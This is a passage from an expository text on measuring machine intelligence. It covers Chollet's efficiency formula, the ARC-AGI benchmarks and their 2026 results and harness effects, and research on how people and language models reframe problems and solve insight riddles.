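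Chollet therefore distinguishes between the learning process and the program it produces. For OpenAI Five, the process is the training algorithm and the program is the finished Dota player. He treats skill as a property of the program and intelligence as a property of the process, so a match against a champion tests only the player's skill.

### The formula

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, measures information by the length of the shortest program. For a system facing a range of tasks T, its intelligence is

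I = average over T of [ ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it. C is a course of training, and the sum covers every course that brings the system up to the required skill, each weighted by its probability P(C). A system that learns the task only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

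- Priors (P) are the part of the solution that the system already contains when training starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a chess learner that has memorized a thousand poems pays almost nothing for them.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information available in each round of training, added up over all rounds. A repeated example adds nothing for a system that absorbed it the first time, but it adds to the total of one that did not.
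- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the part of the solution that is missing from both the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits labels every number above zero "true". The next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly. If the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on later ones, generalization difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's score however well it performs. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to favor agents that predict the simpler pattern, whereas Chollet's gives credit only on tasks where the simplest rule from training is not enough for the later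 examples.

To illustrate the formula, suppose two agents learn a game whose shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. Both start with 400 of those bits, so priors are 0.4. Ten training examples contain another 300 bits, 30 in each. The agents have to work out the last 300 themselves, so generalization difficulty is 0.3.

The first agent fully learns each example the first time it sees it and reaches the required skill after 10 trials. The second goes through the same 10 examples 100 times and reaches the same skill after 1,000 trials. If on average half of each example is still new to the second agent on each trial, its total is 15,000 bits, or 15 times the length of the solution.

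| Agent | Trials | Priors | Experience | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow | 1,000 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.02 |

Both agents would get the same score on a benchmark given after training, but by Chollet's formula the fast agent scores about 22 times as high. The ratio isn't 100 because both agents started with the same knowledge and because later examples contained less that was new to the slow agent.

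As with every earlier measure of breadth, someone has to choose the range of tasks. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, and he argues that human intelligence is specialized too. For example, people can find a route close to the shortest through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

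Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's is uncomputable. It also leaves out computing power, time and energy, which Chollet mentions as other kinds of efficiency that a measure could include. He does not present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This is fair, because most people would consider a retired judge intelligent if she learns slowly now but reasons superbly about law, and the formula gives little weight to ability she already has.

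### Grid puzzles

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to control the terms he couldn't calculate. He kept priors equal by using puzzles that contain no words or cultural symbols and require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together and persist, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry. He limited experience by providing only about three solved examples per puzzle, making every puzzle different, and keeping some secret so that developers can't solve them in advance.

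In one of Chollet's sample puzzles, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. A simplified version fits in one row of cells, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R . . . B . | . . . R B . |
| Second example | . B . . R . | . B R . . . |
| Test | R . B . . . | ? |

The first example alone might mean that red moves three cells to the right, but in the second, red moves two cells to the left. "Red moves toward blue until they touch" fits both, so the answer is `. R B . . .`. People find the puzzle easy because they see R as an object that can move and contact as a reason to stop. A program that processes the row as six unrelated symbols has to learn both ideas before it can find the rule.

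The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, and 200 of them were private. The solver had to choose the output grid's size and fill in every cell, and got three attempts. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2024, a method that kept training during the test on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%.

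ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but required more steps of reasoning, and an average puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winning entry in that year's competition solved 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and the best reached 91.25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had already scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

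The foundation thinks that some of this progress came from the data developers used for training. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The new puzzles don't have to match the private test puzzles exactly. If they include enough similar puzzles across the same range, the model has little left to work out during the test.

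When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colors, in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the same colors ARC-AGI uses. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. How much this raised its score is unknown, because a person who had seen many of the puzzles would also remember the colors, but might still have to work out each new one.

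### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public ones for demonstration, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition in which the systems run offline. The foundation designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and to have few rules in common with them.

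The designers checked that each game was new by comparing the programs that solve the games. If a single program could solve two games and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar. This check uses description length, the number of symbols needed to write something down in a given language, in place of the length in Chollet's formula, which cannot be computed.

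In the public game cd82, the player has to discover what the keys do and how to win. The screen includes a container, some paint and, at the top left, a target picture. One key turns the container and another applies paint. The player wins by turning the container so that the paint lands on the correct side, and repeating this until the result matches the target. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished every level.

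Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on this game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus had identified what the first key did by its fourth move and had detected paint appearing by its sixth, but never connected the two facts to the target picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misidentified it as a game about sand physics. Both models often mistook a new game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Pong.

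Opus won the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 moves. It had misunderstood what clicking did, but the level was simple enough to win anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, and Opus kept clicking the targets. A win on one level is therefore weak evidence that the player has learned the game.

### Counting moves against a human baseline

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the system's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

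level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores 0%. Only moves made in the game count, so the amount of computation between moves doesn't affect the score.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that plays the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people scores only 25%. The score combines how far a system gets with how quickly it learns, so a system that finishes the game can rank below one that doesn't.

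The baseline was originally the second-best result among about ten people playing for the first time. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median result among those who completed the level, because an unlucky early choice could make a tight baseline impossible to match. The change barely affected the leading models' scores. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported launch scores from 0.00% to 0.37% under the old baseline, and the foundation's revised scores ranged from 0.10% to 0.50%. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the top scorer, but differences this small are weak evidence of which model learns better.

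ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. An average person does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. The baseline is also stricter than the term "median human" suggests, because the median for each level excludes people who gave up or got stuck before finishing it.

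### The scores through 2026

The table follows the best-known results on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Month | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
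| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not given |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not given |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not given |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The harness column matters as much as the scores. Until Astra, ARC Prize published official results only from its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. With Astra, it also began reporting results from the Provider Adapter, a second harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

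ARC Prize's results table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each release without naming the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% must be an adapter result, since Astra's best standard score was 62.7%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the adapter to reach 100%. The October and November scores for Claude and Gemini may well come from adapters too, so they are not evidence that those models beat Astra's 62.7% under standard conditions.

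Even under the standard conditions, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, so the rise is due to much more than a change of harness.

ARC-AGI-3 also separates models that score similarly on the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can find a rule in a few finished examples evidently may not be good at working out which experiments to run, though part of the gap may reflect how the test handled memory.

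### Why memory moved the score by 37 points

In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for about 40 screens at most. In one public game, the sixth level takes people about 50 moves, so by the end of a level that long, the model no longer had access to the first screens.

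When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model. Sol also produced about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to start its reasoning over before each move.

Astra's results show the same effect at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

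| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known 37-point gap is the difference between the best results in each column. At the same effort, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score, and even without reasoning, Astra scores 34 points higher than its best standard result.

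Hidden reasoning seems to be only part of the explanation. In the bottom row, reasoning is switched off, so the adapter should have little of it to preserve, yet the score still rises by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably comes from keeping a usable record of a long game. With reasoning off, the model may also work through problems in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. This may be why it scores higher in that harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning.

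ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with their memory intact. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, while a model on the standard harness has to rely on what it wrote down.

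The adapter also differs from a harness designed for these games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game outside those three, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. If a game's score was below 80, they replayed it with a second model and kept the better result, whereas the human players had one attempt at each game.

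The foundation took the Duke result as proof that models had no trouble reading the grids, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend mainly on perception rather than planning. The Duke result does not rule this out, because that harness let the model run code, which can pick out objects in a grid. If perception was the obstacle, ARC-AGI-3 had the same weakness that critics suspected in the original puzzles, and the low scores of early 2026 understated how well the models could learn.

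### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model that won a game would still need far more moves to explore it than a person. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, in which a leading model that understands how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

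This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI system can learn some new tasks from as little experience as people need. Astra had to discover the rules, so it could not have done this well merely by searching for a long time and then playing perfectly. Its notes, in a shorthand it made up while playing, also suggest it was building a model of each game.

The comparison does favor the machine in one way. Only extra moves lowered Astra's score, while the human players lost no money by making them. The testers paid people $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using few moves, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. Under those terms, it often makes more sense to try a key than to think about what it will do. Neither the people nor the models knew how they would be scored, but the people had a time limit. A fairer comparison would pay a new group for using few moves and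 give them all the time they wanted.

People were still well ahead on other kinds of efficiency, such as cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. Chollet's formula doesn't count such costs, so they don't undermine Astra's score under his definition. They would matter under Pei Wang's definition, which requires a system to work within limited resources.

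### What saturation shows

Astra met the standard the foundation set for beating ARC-AGI-3, which was to match human efficiency on games the system had never seen. A collection of specialized systems such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo would fail this test, because no specialist for the private games exists in advance. Success on it is therefore much better evidence of generality than another high score on known tasks.

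ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. In business, by contrast, the same decision may succeed one year and fail the next, and nobody has checked beforehand that success is possible.

The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a person can acquire, and many of those take months or years of practice. A system that forgot what it learned from one day to the next could master every game and still be unable to learn a trade. The adapter solves the problem of memory only within a game.

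ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and is planning a fourth version. It describes the series as measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people, though a critic might say it keeps moving the target. With this approach, a single version can rule out systems that fail it but can't confirm that a system that passes is general.

### Whether practice on similar games counts

The number of moves measures only the experience a system has during the test. Chollet's formula also counts priors, which include everything engineers built into the system and everything it learned from data before starting the task.

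Suppose a third agent has practiced on a million games similar to the one whose solution takes 1,000 bits. It starts with 950 of the bits instead of 400. The ten examples supply 30 more, leaving 20 for the agent to work out. Priors are now 0.95, experience is 0.03 and generalization difficulty is 0.02, so the result is 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. The agent may need even fewer trials than the fast learner, yet it scores no better than the slow one. Practice lowers its score both by increasing what the agent already knows and by reducing what it still has to work out.

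So training on similar games counts as prior knowledge, and a low number of moves shows that a system learns efficiently only if its prior knowledge is known to be modest. ARC Prize tries to limit prior knowledge by keeping the test games private, making them unlike the public ones, and excluding systems prepared specially for the test. But nobody outside a company knows how closely the private games resemble any that the company may have generated for training. The evidence from Gemini concerns an earlier model and the older puzzles, and does not show that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

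People also bring priors. Most adults in San Francisco, where the testing took place, have probably played some video games, and everyone has spent a lifetime moving objects around. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which is hard to do for a person and a model trained on much of the internet. The mismatch is smaller than it sounds because irrelevant knowledge, such as medieval tax law, does not help Astra find out what a key does.

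A harder problem is that practice can teach both particular rules and ways of learning. A system that has played a million grid games may have learned that keys open doors of the same color. It may also have learned how to investigate by changing one thing at a time, noticing what stays the same, and dropping a theory when it fails. Chollet treats strategies for learning as part of intelligence, not as an advantage to correct for. But his formula counts everything in the initial system that shortens the description of the solution, and he concedes that the line between knowing about the world and knowing how to learn is partly subjective.

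The competition for offline systems raises the same problem, but outsiders can inspect it there because the winners have to publish their methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a freely available model on a single graphics processor. The system tests its guesses with short series of moves, then writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files it can reread. It did not train on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices.

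Some of that system's ability to investigate came from the person who told it to keep a list of rejected guesses. By Chollet's original argument, that part of the intelligence belongs to the designer. But the advice would be useful in almost any unfamiliar game, and a student who learned it from a teacher would get credit for using it well. Whether it should count as skill supplied by the designer or as better learning depends on how much it helps on other kinds of tasks, which could be tested by giving the same system unfamiliar tasks that are not grid games.

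## Changing how a problem is represented

A problem can be hard or easy depending on how the solver describes it. The Königsberg bridge puzzle became easy once Euler counted the bridges at each land area instead of thinking about routes. A problem representation consists of the objects, moves and goal that someone uses to search for a solution. Reframing means replacing one representation with another that makes a solution easier to find.

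Psychologists have studied reframing in people for about a century, and AI researchers have tried to automate it since the 1960s. Recent tests show that language models often apply a familiar framing where it no longer fits. Models that reason at length before answering make this mistake much less often.

### Problem spaces

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, described problem solving as search through a problem space. The space contains every state the problem can be in, the moves that lead from one state to another, and a goal. In the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, each disk can be on any of three pegs, so there are 27 states. A move transfers the top disk from one peg to another, but never onto a smaller disk. The goal is to move all three disks from the first peg to the last, which takes at least seven moves.

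A solver can explore every state in a space of 27 states. In a larger space, it needs rules of thumb about which moves to try first, such as preferring moves that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. These rules speed up the search within a space, but they don't help much if the space itself is a bad way to describe the problem.

### The mutilated chessboard

A domino covers two adjacent squares of a chessboard, and 32 dominoes can cover all 64 squares in nearly 13 million ways. In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after two diagonally opposite corners are removed.

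Most people start by trying to cover the cut chessboard with dominoes. Each failed attempt rules out only one arrangement, and there are far too many for a person to try. Considering the colors of the squares shows at once that the task is impossible. Diagonally opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

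| | Placing dominoes | Counting colors |
|---|---|---|
| State | Which squares are still uncovered | How many squares of each color are uncovered |
| Start | 62 particular squares | (32, 30) |
| Move | Cover two adjacent squares | Subtract 1 from both numbers |
| Goal | No squares left | (0, 0) |

The second representation allows only one sequence of moves, which stops at (2, 0) after 30 dominoes. The solver has dropped the position of every domino and added color, which isn't part of the rules, so the same puzzle could be posed on a blank board.

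Counting colors can prove that a covering is impossible, but because it ignores the squares' positions, equal counts do not guarantee that a covering exists. Suppose someone instead removes the two squares next to a corner, which share a color, and two squares of the other color elsewhere. The board then has 30 squares of each color, but no domino can cover the isolated corner.

### How people find a new representation

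In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Simon gave people four versions of the mutilated board: one blank, one colored, one with the names of two colors written on its squares, and one with the words "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle fastest, and people with the blank board took longest. Chessboard colors look like decoration, but bread and butter are a familiar pair, so the words helped people notice that every domino must cover one of each.

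Kaplan and Simon also found that it helped people to look for what stayed the same across their failed attempts. For example, the two squares left over always have the same color. They concluded that insight is also a kind of search. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) summarizes their account as a shift from searching within the first problem space to searching within another.

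The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson focused on why people's first representation of a problem keeps them from solving it. In his theory, past experience leads people to assume restrictions that the problem does not contain, or to group its elements in an unhelpful way. They reach an impasse, which they escape by relaxing a restriction or regrouping the elements.

Matchstick puzzles show both kinds of escape. The solver has to make a false equation in Roman numerals true by moving one stick. In XI = III + III, the solver has to stop seeing X as a single symbol and slide one of its sticks to make a V, which gives VI = III + III. In III = III + III, the solver has to drop the assumption that only the numerals can change and turn the plus sign into an equals sign, which gives III = III = III.

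*Leveraging Speech* recorded people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles like these. After their first success, people kept changing how they talked about later puzzles and named the puzzle type increasingly often, but only if the same type came up again. They seem to have reused the new representation.

How much reframing a puzzle requires also depends on what the solver already knows. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) found that chess experts did better on the mutilated board than other people but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. Chess players are used to thinking about the color of squares, because a bishop can never leave the color it starts on, so they had less to change in how they represented the problem. A language model that has read about the puzzle may not need to reframe it at all.

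### Making the change a subject for AI

In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Saul Amarel asked how a program might improve its own description of a problem. His example was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank or in the boat, they eat the missionaries there.

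A literal description of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle records the location of each of the six people and the boat. Each can be on either bank, so there are 2⁷ = 128 states, even ignoring positions in the middle of a crossing. But the missionaries are interchangeable under the rules, as are the cannibals, so it is enough to record how many of each are on the left bank and where the boat is. That leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, of which only 20 are safe.

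Amarel also proved that the rule about the boat is redundant, because the boat is always safe if both banks are safe before and after the crossing. A program can therefore treat a whole crossing as one move, without separate steps for loading and unloading. He then noticed that any solution run backward, with the banks exchanged, is also a solution. A program that uses this symmetry needs to search only half as deep.

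Amarel's last reformulation came from laying the states out on a grid, where the safe ones formed a Z. The top and bottom lines are the states with all the missionaries on one bank, and the diagonal is the states where each bank has as many missionaries as cannibals. Moving along a line is easy, but a solver can pass from one line to the next in only a few places. A program that plans only between those places can solve versions with much larger groups in at most three large steps and fill in the individual crossings afterward.

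Amarel thought that programs of his day could probably switch from naming each person to counting people, and could prove a symmetry once someone had suggested it. Programs that looked for symmetries seemed feasible to him. He did not settle how a program would come up with something like the grid, or whether a picture that helps people notice a pattern would help a machine.

The changes he expected to be easy mostly remove details, and a program can check which details the rules depend on. The chessboard is harder because the rules don't mention color, so a program that only removed irrelevant details would never introduce color.

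### Whether people still frame the problems

Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people still do most of the work of representing problems for AI. Computers became good at chess only after people turned the game into a tree of possible moves. With language models, people choose the architecture, the training data, the training task and the way words become numbers, and the computer only adjusts the model's parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and thinks a generally intelligent system would have to create its own representations.

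One of his examples concerns Bongard problems, in which a solver sees six drawings on the left and six on the right and has to say what the left-hand ones have in common that the others lack. A developer named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. He then changed the task from an open question to a multiple-choice one, so that the network only had to choose which of two images belonged with the left-hand group. The network did reasonably well on this version of the task.

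Roitblat also uses an analogy from Kaplan and Simon, in which a person looking for a diamond in a dark room can grope along the floor or look for the light switch. He argues that current AI models can do either, but can't change from one to the other unless their designers built in both.

This describes chess programs and Kharagorgiev's network fairly, but it fits language models less well. Roitblat's list of human contributions mostly covers how a model is made, not how it handles a particular problem. People did not choose their own brains or first languages either. Given a word problem, a language model may write equations, a table or a program, often without being told which to use. GPT-6 Astra also chose its own shorthand for the games in ARC-AGI-3.

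Roitblat relies on a distinction between well-structured problems, which have a definite problem space and goal, and ill-structured ones, which do not. Simon had taken the opposite view decades earlier in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. He called the boundary vague and saw no reason to think that AI would need unknown techniques to solve ill-structured problems.

There is also some evidence from inside the models. Mystery BlocksWorld is a puzzle about planning how to stack blocks, in which unrelated words replace the usual names for the moves. Earlier chat models solved almost none of these puzzles. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a reasoning model's internal representation of the disguised puzzle changes as it works. Inserting the later representations early in the model's reasoning improved its accuracy, so the change itself was helping the model.

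A model's comments on its own reasoning are weaker evidence that it has changed how it represents a problem. Models sometimes interrupt themselves with a phrase such as "let's reevaluate", which looks like insight. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined such shifts in Qwen2.5 and Llama models working on cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems and sliding-car puzzles. The shifts were rare and usually went with lower accuracy. Accuracy may be lower partly because models reconsider most when a problem is hard for them. Making the models reconsider when they were uncertain did improve their results.

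Roitblat predicted that models would be unable to solve insight problems that have no known answer. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, although an open problem does not always require a new representation. Roitblat's other main point, that a correct answer does not show how the model reached it, still holds. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) therefore uses brainteasers that can be solved either with a creative idea or by working through the possibilities, and examines which method models use.

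### Restating a problem

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, measured how much a model's success depends on the wording of a problem. They gave eight models 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming, each in its original form and in several rewrites. Some rewrites spelled out intermediate goals, some presented the problem as a different kind of task, and some removed the story and left only the structure. Every rewrite had to keep the same meaning and correct answer.

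The models averaged 56.0% on the original wording and 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if any version of it led to a correct answer. Because more versions also give a model more chances to be right by luck, Zhang and colleagues ran a check on GPT-4o-mini. It solved 43.7% of the problems with one attempt at the original wording and 54.8% with six attempts at the same wording. It solved 60.3% with the original and five ordinary paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original and the structured rewrites, so the type of rewrite mattered as well as the number of attempts.

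Picking a good rewrite in advance was much harder. From a second set of 1,064 problems, GPT-4o selected 208 to rewrite and how to rewrite them. The eight models' accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o information on which kinds of rewrite had worked for which kinds of problem in the first set. This time it selected 199 problems, and accuracy on them rose by 11 points.

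GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about how well late-2026 models choose. The rewrites were also much milder than the change that solves the chessboard problem. Zhang and colleagues did not allow rewrites to give away most of the solution, as advice to count the colors would have done.

### Riddles with the trick removed

A solver can also reframe a problem unnecessarily. A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote a second version in which he rides out on Monday, so Friday is just a day of the week. They made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine language models and 100 people.

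| | Genuine riddles | Twins without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of the cases where the models got a riddle's twin wrong, they had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Memory seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40% of each genuine riddle, some models could complete up to 43% of them almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed its twin.

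People and models were tested under different conditions. Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models could use whatever they remembered. On the other hand, people had unlimited time, while none of the models ran in the mode that lets them reason at length. Results also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall and usually recognized that a twin needed no trick.

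Reasoning at length probably makes a large difference. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 new ones with different answers. Leading models solved almost all the originals. On the altered puzzles, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 60% right, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, got 30%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

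Some of the altered puzzles are questionable. In one, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge and "without getting a single fur wet". The puzzle says the day is hot, which counts against the obvious answer that the river is frozen. A multiple-choice version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A wrong answer may reflect a strained question more than rigid thinking.

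### Riddles that models have not memorized

Removing the trick tests whether a model can avoid reframing when it isn't needed. Testing whether a model can reframe when it has to requires riddles it does not already know. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, used Japanese children's riddles, which often depend on puns or on breaking a written character into parts. A famous example is "Which bread can nobody eat?" The answer is a frying pan, because *pan* is Japanese for bread.

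On 120 of the riddles, 126 people averaged 52.9%. Models that reason at length averaged 17.6%, and other models 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest of the 38 models, was far ahead of the rest and close to the human average. The human average is a rough guide because each person answered 20 riddles, and the most common scores were 0 and 20. Mizumoto and colleagues see this as typical of insight problems, but people who gave up or looked up the answers could produce the same pattern.

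The models sometimes mentioned the right answer in their reasoning and then gave a different one. This happened in 39% of the wrong answers from xAI's Grok 4 and 5% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures count any appearance of the right words, even in a long list of guesses, so they probably overstate how often a model found the solution. Still, they suggest that coming up with a new interpretation and recognizing that it is right are separate skills.

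### Using objects in unusual ways

In 1935 the psychologist Karl Duncker described a problem in which people had to fix a candle to a wall using only matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this hard because they see the box as a container. The problem becomes easier if the experimenter puts the tacks beside the box instead of in it.

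*CreativityBench* (2026) tests something similar in AI agents. To reach a goal, the agent has to work out which properties of the available objects or their parts would let them serve a purpose they weren't made for. Unlike the answer to a riddle, the solution also has to meet physical constraints, so an idea that wouldn't work gets no credit.

Another common test asks for as many unusual uses of an object as possible. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) gave models 16 ordinary objects, asked for creative uses and told them the ideas could be silly or impractical. This measures how many original ideas a model can produce on request, but not reframing in Duncker's sense, because the instructions already tell the model to ignore the object's normal purpose. In the candle problem, people have to discover for themselves that doing so would help.

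### What a fair test must conceal

Famous insight puzzles can't test insight in language models because their solutions are widely available online. A model that explains the coloring argument for the mutilated chessboard may have worked it out or read it, and its answer would look the same either way. Changing the numbers or the story is not enough, since coloring arguments are a standard method for tiling problems. The model could recognize the type of problem and apply the method, much as the chess experts could draw on what they knew about colors.

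A fair test has to conceal the method as well as the answer. Mizumoto and colleagues propose keeping some riddles private and writing others after a model's training data ends. This prevents the model from memorizing those riddles, but the model may still have learned how such riddles usually work. Testers would also need problems whose key idea is unfamiliar in their field and that are too big to solve by trying every possibility.

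The test must also not reveal when a trick is needed. If every problem in a set requires an unusual idea, a model can do well by always looking for one. Fascendini and colleagues prevent this by pairing each riddle with an ordinary counterpart, and their method would work for other kinds of problems. A tester could mix boards that dominoes can cover with boards that they can't, and ask for an arrangement each time without saying that some have none. A model that treated every board as solvable would keep placing dominoes forever or make up an answer.

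Even then, the tester has chosen the question. In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied how people find problems for themselves. They asked art students to arrange some objects from a collection and make a drawing. Students who handled more of the objects before drawing, and who kept changing their plans, tended to make drawings that experts judged more original.

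An equivalent test for an AI system might give it a large set of hospital records but no question to answer. Experts would judge the questions it asked alongside questions from human researchers, without knowing which were which. The experts would disagree, which is the same difficulty that led Burnell and colleagues to leave creativity out of their list of faculties. The testers could get firmer evidence by investigating the questions to see which led to a discovery, but that could take years.

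## Forming new concepts

Counting colors solves the mutilated chessboard problem with a concept the solver already has. Other problems require a new concept. For someone who knows only the counting numbers, 3 − 5 has no answer. Negative numbers provide an answer to this and every other subtraction. They also describe debts, floors below ground and temperatures below freezing.

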